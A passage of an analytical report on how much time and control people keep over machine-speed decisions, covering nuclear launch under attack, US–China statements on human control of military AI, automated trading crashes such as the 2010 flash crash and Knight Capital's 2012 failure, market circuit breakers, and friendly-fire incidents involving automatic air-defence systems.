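Some proposals would take nuclear missiles off alert, for instance by physically changing them so that nobody can fire them quickly. Critics reject this because in a crisis each side might rush to make its missiles ready again, and the slower side would be a tempting target. A Pentagon review reached the same conclusion in 2010.

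Critics of launch under attack, including Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists, answer that submarines already guarantee retaliation. Waiting could lose the silo-based missiles if the attack is real, but launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, and the missiles can't be recalled. Documents in the National Security Archive show that the option has also had critics inside the US government.

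Much in the Pentagon-commissioned study supports these critics. Chambers and colleagues consider an all-out strike on American nuclear forces extremely unlikely, and think Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy most of them without a breakthrough in finding submarines. They say successive administrations have avoided relying on launch under attack. They also consider a mistaken launch extremely unlikely, because officials identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. So the attack that the option deters and the mistaken launch that it risks are both unlikely, and neither side has a reliable estimate of either probability. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

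The case for dropping launch under attack is stronger for the United States because it would still have its submarines if it waited and the attack proved real. It could also drop the policy while keeping its missiles on alert, which would avoid a race to make them ready again. Chambers and colleagues object that Russia might learn of the change, but Russian planners would still face the submarines. The objection carries more weight if a first strike could cut the president off from those submarines, so resilient communications matter more than the exact minute of launch.

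A country that depends more on land-based missiles has a harder choice. China has about 320 silos in its northern deserts, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, and the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is working towards launching on warning. China's expansion of its submarine force could eventually reduce the pressure to launch on warning.

### The US-Chinese statement on human control

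On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). BusinessLIVE reported that China's official summary made the same point (*Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree*, 2024). The governments did not define human control or agree on any way to check it.

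Two years later, no official talks had followed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that he told CNBC humans should always be involved in military decisions. China's state news agency gave a looser version, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

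The new understanding is wider than the 2024 one because it covers conventional weapons, but it is also less firm. Neither side put it in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

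Like the loop categories, a promise of human control specifies who decides but not how long that person has, so a president with two minutes to think would satisfy the 2024 statement. The statement also doesn't cover the machines that produce the warning. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told The New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to fire. If an AI system reports an attack with great confidence and the president has no time to ask what the report is based on, the president's decision may add little to the machine's assessment.

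## What automated trading shows about acting faster than people can intervene

Financial markets provide a much better record of decisions made at machine speed than nuclear forces do. Exchanges log every trade, so after an accident, regulators can trace who sold what and when. Markets have also had enough accidents for researchers to compare them.

### Limits that people set beforehand

A trading algorithm is a program that reads prices and other data, works out whether to buy or sell, and sends the order to an exchange. The fastest firms keep their computers next to the exchange's and can respond to a new price in well under a thousandth of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, so a program that sends an order every millisecond would send about 200 before its supervisor could press a key.

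A firm that had a person approve every order would almost always lose good prices to faster traders. Trading firms instead decide in advance how large an order the program may send, how many shares it may hold and how much it may lose before it has to stop. This form of advance authorisation works well as long as the staff have thought of the limit that turns out to matter.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

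On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent in minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash and published the standard account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

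Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

It left the selling to a program, which aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. The program took no account of the price or of how long the sale would take. On the three previous days, according to figures in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, the market had traded an average of 2,397,639 contracts in a 405-minute day. At that pace, the sale would have taken well over two hours:

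75,000 ÷ (0.09 × 2,397,639 ÷ 405) ≈ 141 minutes

In fact the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, roughly five times as fast. Trading was much heavier than usual, partly in reaction to the sale itself. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They soon began selling again, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the fund company's program sold even faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

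By 2:45:28, buyers had orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to interrupt a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a given level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then set a new price by auction, as it did every morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

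Hardly anyone could have worked out in five seconds why prices were falling. The volunteers who watched traffic clips for Lu and her colleagues needed about seven seconds just to count the cars. The pause probably helped because programs and alert traders could place new orders to buy before any more automatic sales went through. People at the exchange had used their judgement earlier, when they chose the threshold and the length of the pause. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but a single case can't prove it, since lower prices were also attracting buyers.

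Many individual shares went on falling after the pause. Trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, which gave staff time to check what was going on, but the firms that stopped were also the ones that usually bought when others wanted to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

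### Starting the fall and making it worse

Kirilenko and his co-authors used records identifying the account behind each E-mini trade to check the popular claim that high-frequency traders caused the whole crash. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Those 16 generated about 34 per cent of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29 per cent on the day itself.

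The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, while the fund company was selling 75,000. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, his slides for a talk on the research, Kyle concluded that the traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it. He thought they slowed the fall at first by buying, then worsened it by selling what they had bought. Shortly before the five-second pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts in a hurry, and prices dropped considerably further.

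Kirilenko and colleagues also compared how traders' holdings moved with prices from second to second. They found no significant change in this pattern for high-frequency traders as prices fell, although it did change for slower intermediaries. The comparison can't establish causation, because holdings and prices affect each other, and the records cover only completed trades, not withdrawn orders. Still, the results suggest that the fastest programs behaved during the crash much as they did on other days.

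The fund company's program also followed its users' instructions, but it had no price limit, which a person selling by hand would probably have applied without thinking. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both people and programs.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a fraud known as spoofing, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Specialists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

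### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had about 45 minutes to react when its own software failed on the morning of 1 August 2012. The software sent out millions of unwanted orders in that time, and the firm lost over $460 million. The best account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

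Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

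In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When customers' orders reached that server, the signal started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept buying and selling long after each order was complete. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second.

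An internal system at Knight sent staff the first warning at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. By the opening, it had sent 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them straight away.

Once trading began, senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

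Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers still had Power Peg, and new orders now activated it.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, about six times as long as the seven minutes Blair gives a president to deliberate, but they spent much of it without knowing what was wrong. More time would have meant more unwanted trades. The SEC pointed out that they could have disconnected the router without finding the fault first, and criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to do so. Disconnecting would have let down customers, and staff may have thought the problem was small in the first minutes, though the SEC's order doesn't record what each person believed at each moment. But at an average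 loss of $10 million a minute, even a mistaken shutdown would almost certainly have cost less than waiting for a diagnosis.

A simple comparison of orders entering and leaving Knight's router would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when it accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

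The US market access rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### A false headline about tariffs

Traders can also act on political news before anyone has checked it. On 7 April 2025, with markets falling over President Trump's new tariffs, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, whether Trump might pause them for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Soon after 10 a.m., a headline on X claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China. The headline seems to have come from a misreading of the interview, according to AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025).

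About a minute later, an account called "Walter Bloomberg" repeated the claim. The account has no connection with Bloomberg News but had more than 850,000 followers, as NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) explains. CNBC, a business channel that many traders watch, broadcast the claim at 10:15 while its hosts said they were still trying to verify it, according to Mediaite's *Viral X Post Falsely Claiming Trump May Back Down on Tariffs*. Reuters then published it, citing CNBC, though no one had obtained a statement from Hassett.

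Roberts (2025) reports in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause sends markets* that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7 per cent and then lost nearly all of the gain. NPR put the swing at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. According to PolitiFact, CNBC reported at 10:33 that the White House had called the story "fake news". The largest movements therefore came a quarter of an hour before the public denial.

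The Wall Street Journal attributed the episode to headlines that set off high-frequency trading, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. That is likely, since many firms have software that reads headlines and trades on them. But people watching CNBC could also buy within seconds, and the press accounts don't separate their trades from the programs' trades.

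A trader could sensibly buy even if she doubted the headline. Suppose a share costs 100 before the news and will be worth 108 if the news is true. She can buy at 101 if she acts at once, and if the news is false she can sell again at 100. With *p* as the probability that it is true, she expects to profit if:

7*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 12.5%

If the trader spends ten minutes checking and the price reaches 107, she can gain at most 1. Her deadline comes from other traders, as in the rivalry between states that Watson describes. In practice, the price might drop too fast for her to sell at 100, so she would need to be more confident before buying.

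Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on the higher tariffs for most countries, excluding China, and the S&P 500 rose by 9.5 per cent. Anyone who had bought on the false report and held made money, so traders have little reason to be more careful next time.

### Pauses, price bands and kill switches

After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced a circuit breaker for individual shares. If a price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, exchanges had to stop trading in that share for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The halt came only after trades at bad prices had happened. From 2013, regulators replaced this rule with price bands, which prevent trades too far from the recent average price.

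Brokers, exchanges and regulators now use several safeguards together:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| US market-wide circuit breaker, final level | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
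| Price bands for single shares | The price reaches the edge of its band, usually 5% from the recent average for large companies | Trading continues only inside the band, and stops for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| CME Velocity Logic | A futures price moves too far too quickly | Trading in that contract stops for a few seconds |
| Broker's order limits | An order exceeds a preset size, price or capital limit | The broker's system rejects it |
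| Kill switch | Staff or software detect a fault | The firm or exchange cancels waiting orders and can block new ones |

Velocity Logic pauses typically last 2 to 10 seconds, according to Topstep's *CME Velocity Logic*, a guide for futures traders. Like the pause in 2010, they let traders rebuild the list of waiting orders but give people almost no time to investigate. The 15-minute halt is long enough for a firm to call its customers and check whether a headline is true. It applies only when prices fall, so it could not have interrupted the surge of April 2025.

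Order limits and kill switches would have been more useful to Knight than a market-wide pause, because the S&P 500 did not collapse that morning. European Union rules require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, however, and if it is manual, staff need to know when to press it. A preset limit on the firm's total position would have stopped Knight's router without anyone having to decide.

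### Whether pauses calm markets

An automatic trading halt, or circuit breaker, may cause the fall it is meant to stop. Suppose the market is down 6.5 per cent, trading will halt at 7 per cent, and an investor must sell today. She has reason to sell immediately, because a halt could leave her unable to. If enough others do the same, they push the market over the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model Hui Chen and three colleagues present in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it.

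China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the market hit the second threshold within a couple of minutes of reopening from the first halt. The regulator suspended the system that night, after four days of use.

The American breaker did better in March 2020, when it stopped trading on four days as the pandemic spread. Prices fell further after some of the halts, but never reached the 13 per cent threshold for the next one. The wider gap between the American thresholds probably helped, because a market that reopened down 7 per cent could fall another 6 percentage points before trading stopped again. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading. However, its members had an interest in defending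 a mechanism they ran, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without it.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared American shares whose trading was paused with similar shares whose trading wasn't. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a more accurate price, but that volatility was higher afterwards and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. On this evidence, a pause does more to help a market absorb information than to calm it.

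Halting some securities while others keep trading can itself cause confusion. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered almost 1,300 trading pauses in shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like a single share. When trading in some of a fund's holdings was paused, traders couldn't tell what the fund was worth, and several funds fell much further than the shares they held.

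### Official work on AI trading

Regulators have begun to ask whether newer AI will make these problems worse. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in October 2024 that more than half of patent applications for algorithmic trading since 2020 had involved AI, up from 19 per cent in 2017, though patents are weak evidence of what firms use. The IMF expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but possibly faster and more volatile under stress, and it advised exchanges to adapt their circuit breakers. It also found that investment funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, more often than other funds but not at machine speed.

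The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms might rely on the same few models and so buy and sell together. It also warned that a program trained to make profits might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. The committee presented this second possibility as a risk to watch for and reported no case of it. Staff have more difficulty foreseeing which limits they will need when a program learns its own strategy, but a cap on the program's total position works the same way however it chooses its trades.

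## Supervising weapons that fire by themselves

Some weapons act before a person could approve each step, as trading programs do. Since around 1980, navies and armies have bought defences that can detect a possible threat, classify it as hostile and fire without an order. A person usually supervises these systems and can, in principle, stop them.

### Why the defences became automatic

The anti-ship missile described earlier, which travels at 300 metres a second, reaches the ship 100 seconds after it appears on radar. Long-range interceptors use up most of that time. If they miss, many ships have one last defence, Phalanx, a radar-guided gun effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometres. The missile covers that distance in five seconds, and a supersonic missile at 900 metres a second covers it in less than two. On land, a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away, averaging 200 metres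 a second, hits a tank in half a second. A person takes almost half that time just to react to a flash of light.

Navies also learned that a missile can hit a ship before the crew activates its automatic gun. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew knew about the aircraft, but a lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it hit, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The gun might not have had a clear shot anyway, because part of the ship blocked its view forward.

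### What happens if the operator does nothing

Aegis, the system that links the radars and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, has four modes, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). In three of them, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets criteria the crew has entered, such as speed, height and direction, unless someone stops it.

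Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, can operate in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies a target and recommends firing, and the operator decides. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator intervenes. Crews use automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion.

In automatic mode, Phalanx searches, tracks and fires without a further order, but the crew can set it to hold fire. On the day in 1988 when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, its one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

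Vehicle protection systems such as the Israeli Trophy and Iron Fist leave the least room for intervention. Trophy's radar detects a rocket, its computer calculates whether the rocket will hit the vehicle, and if so, a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. In practice, the crew decides only whether to switch the system on.

| System and mode | Threat | Time available | If the operator does nothing | Quality of source |
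|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, modes that need approval | Aircraft and missiles | 3 min 40 s for the *Vincennes*'s captain | It doesn't fire | Good: official inquiry with recorded data (U.S. Department of Defense) |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fast missiles | Seconds | It fires if the target meets the criteria | Fair: Scharre for the mode, ARI for the time |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Aircraft and missiles | About a minute in the Tornado case below | It doesn't fire | Good for that case: summary of a British inquiry |
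| Patriot, automatic | Ballistic missiles | Seconds | It fires | Weak: ARI, an advocacy group |
| Phalanx, automatic | Missiles that other defences missed | About 2–5 s | It fires | Calculated from approximate speeds and range |
| Trophy and Iron Fist | Rockets and anti-tank missiles | Often under a second; the systems react in milliseconds | It fires | Weak: ARI and a calculation |

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

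On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, combined the ship's recorded data with the crew's testimony. Some of the times are estimates, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | The aircraft, from recorded data | On the *Vincennes* |
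|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away | Radar detects it, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The crew has airline schedules to hand, but the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
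| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to show he has heard |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, and warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

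The whole sequence took 7 minutes and 8 seconds. Captain Will Rogers made his decision about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, but he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers's real decision window was less than a minute. As this report uses the terms, that minute was closer to his review time, and the window was several times longer.

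The first wrong information came from a device that asks an aircraft's transponder to identify it. An operator had pointed the device at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only the airliner's civilian code. The interface was partly at fault, because the device did not follow the aircraft that the operator had selected. The ship's large screens also did not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a smaller display.

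The crew's expectations then affected how they interpreted the data. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. One sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display must have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who passed his reports to Rogers could have checked them by glancing at the console in front of him. An inexperienced officer was coordinating air defence, because Rogers had moved his best officer to a seat beside his own.

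Commanders disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive when so much else was uncertain and so little time was left. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his own computers.

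The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft over the same few minutes and decided that it was no threat, partly because it was giving off no military radar signals. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. His decision was easier, since the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gunfight. Still, he reached the right answer in the same few minutes, so lack of time can't fully explain Rogers's mistake. Rogers had too little attention to spare, and the check he most needed would have taken a second or two.

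The US military was investigating itself, and its published report did not say that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, which Crowe acknowledged in 1992. The recorded data are more trustworthy than the report's opinions. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the data corrected the Pentagon's first account, in which Crowe said that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor.

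### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, and both airmen aboard died.

ARI writes that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and impact, and calls the operator a witness rather than a decision-maker. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, instead gives the crew "about one minute to decide whether to engage". The inquiry is the better source because its members examined the wreckage and the flight recorder and read statements from American witnesses.

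The Tornado had just begun its descent when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's radar showed the supposed missile coming straight at the crew. They asked for an identification signal, got no reply and decided to fire in self-defence. The summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means that it was poorly connected to its headquarters, not that it fired without a human decision.

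Several faults had combined by then. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could have recognised the aircraft by a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

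The inquiry also found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so they had some time that their training taught them not to use. The summary doesn't specify how long they would have had to wait, and a real missile might have hit them first. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigators stressed the failed transponder and found no negligence.

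On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). In Scharre's account, the battery fired by default, without anyone in the chain of command deciding to shoot at that moment. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries had orders to keep their launchers on standby. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered one battery to make its launchers ready as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

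### The *Gettysburg* in December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy investigation released in December 2025.

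The mistake built up over hours and weeks:

- In the 45 days before the incident, the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven with the carrier group whose air defence it coordinated. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.
- From about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., the ship lost Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).
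- The system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment. The sailors on duty did not know that it wasn't working.
- While its helicopter was landing, the ship reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble too.
- Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown".

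The crew wrongly thought the identification system was working, so the lack of a friendly signal looked to them like evidence of an enemy. The Navy later found similar faults on other ships and told reporters that it had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain, who gave the order with a poor grasp of the situation. They judged that his decision was wrong given the information he had, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge him firmly enough. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

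A longer pause before firing would have helped only if someone had used it to ask the carrier where its jets were. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

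A larger loss has already occurred in the war with Iran. Late on 1 March 2026, Washington time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to a US Central Command statement quoted in Schogol's *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*. All six crew members survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* reported Central Command's statement that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that the cause was under investigation. By September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

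Those statements did not identify the weapon, its operating mode or how much time its operators had. Until investigators publish that information, the incident can't count as evidence for or against automatic fire.

The opposite error had occurred in Kuwait at most about a day earlier, on 1 March, when an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reported that no radar detected the drone and no alarm sounded. An automatic gun would have done no better, since it can't fire at something its sensors have missed. Crews who hear of such a loss may fire sooner at the next unknown aircraft, though nobody has shown that this happened in Kuwait.

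### Whether a veto amounts to control

People gave the order to fire on the *Vincennes*, in the Tornado case and on the *Gettysburg*. The systems would have done nothing if they had stayed silent. A supervisor with only a veto is in a weaker position, because she has to work out that something is wrong before the weapon fires:

usable veto time = time from alert to last chance to stop − time to understand − time to act

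Suppose Phalanx alerts its operator five seconds before it fires. She needs about three seconds to take in even a simple display and another half-second to press a button, which leaves about 1.5 seconds to judge whether the machine is mistaken. If the alert comes only two seconds before firing, she has no time to judge and can press the button only as a reflex.

Whether she should press it depends on how likely the target is to be friendly and on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that it is friendly, *F* the number of people who would die if the weapon shot it down, and *M* the number who would die if a real attack got through, stopping the weapon saves more lives on average when:

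*p* > *M* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

For a jet with two people aboard and a battery of 20 soldiers, the threshold is 20 ÷ 22, or 91 per cent, so the supervisor would have to be almost certain that the target was friendly before stopping the weapon. For an airliner carrying 290 people and an attack as deadly as the one on the *Stark*, the threshold is 37 ÷ 327, or 11 per cent. The calculation counts only lives, assumes that a real attack would succeed and ignores the legal protection of civilians. But it shows why a crew that sees "missile" on a screen fires so readily, and why even a modest chance that the target is an airliner ought to stop them.

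If the supervisor learns nothing between the alert and the shot, *p* and the right choice stay the same. Her commander could have made that choice for every such alert weeks earlier, so her veto adds nothing. A veto is a form of control only if she can learn something before the shot that might change her mind, for instance by calling the carrier or checking whether the target is climbing.

The default action also determines whether an officer needs evidence to fire or to hold fire. If she is unsure about an aircraft, a weapon that needs her approval will not fire, but one that she can only veto will. The risk of blame also discourages her from using a veto, because she would have to answer for stopping the weapon if the ship were then lost, but would have followed procedure if she let it fire at a friendly aircraft.

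Rules and labels can shift the burden of proof even when a person must approve the shot. The crew of the *Vincennes* marked the Airbus "assumed enemy" within a minute of detecting it. Crowe later defended Rogers's suspicion that the aircraft was part of the gunboat attack "until proved otherwise", and added, "The proof never came." The airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the distress frequency on which the crew was asking for that proof.

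### Many engagements at once

A supervisor who can control one engagement may be unable to control 20. Suppose a ship comes under attack for one minute, its system selects a new target every three seconds, and the supervisor needs eight seconds to check each one. She can check only seven of the 20 targets. If she checks them in order, she falls further behind with each one and is soon checking targets that the ship has already fired at.

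The "hold fire" command stops a Phalanx from firing at any target, so a supervisor who doubts one target has to give up the gun's protection against the rest. This gives her more reason to let a doubtful shot go ahead during a large attack, when mistakes are also harder to notice.

Rare errors also add up. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that about 60 Patriot units had operated in Iraq alongside 41,000 aircraft sorties, so batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even at an error rate of one in a million, crews should expect a few wrong classifications.

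These errors are rarely independent. The broken identification system and the belief that every jet had landed could have made any returning aircraft a target, and the *Gettysburg* fired at the second jet about a minute after the first. A person who watches the whole attack can sometimes notice a pattern that can't be seen in a single case, such as a series of supposed missiles arriving along the carrier's landing route, but only if she isn't busy checking targets one at a time.

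### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of these systems argue that slower weapons often could not stop an attack in time. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the American destroyer *Gravely* shot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. At 300 metres a second, the missile was between five and six seconds from impact. Requiring approval would have put the crew at risk, and the missile had nobody on board. ARI therefore exempts defences against incoming projectiles from its proposed five-second minimum.

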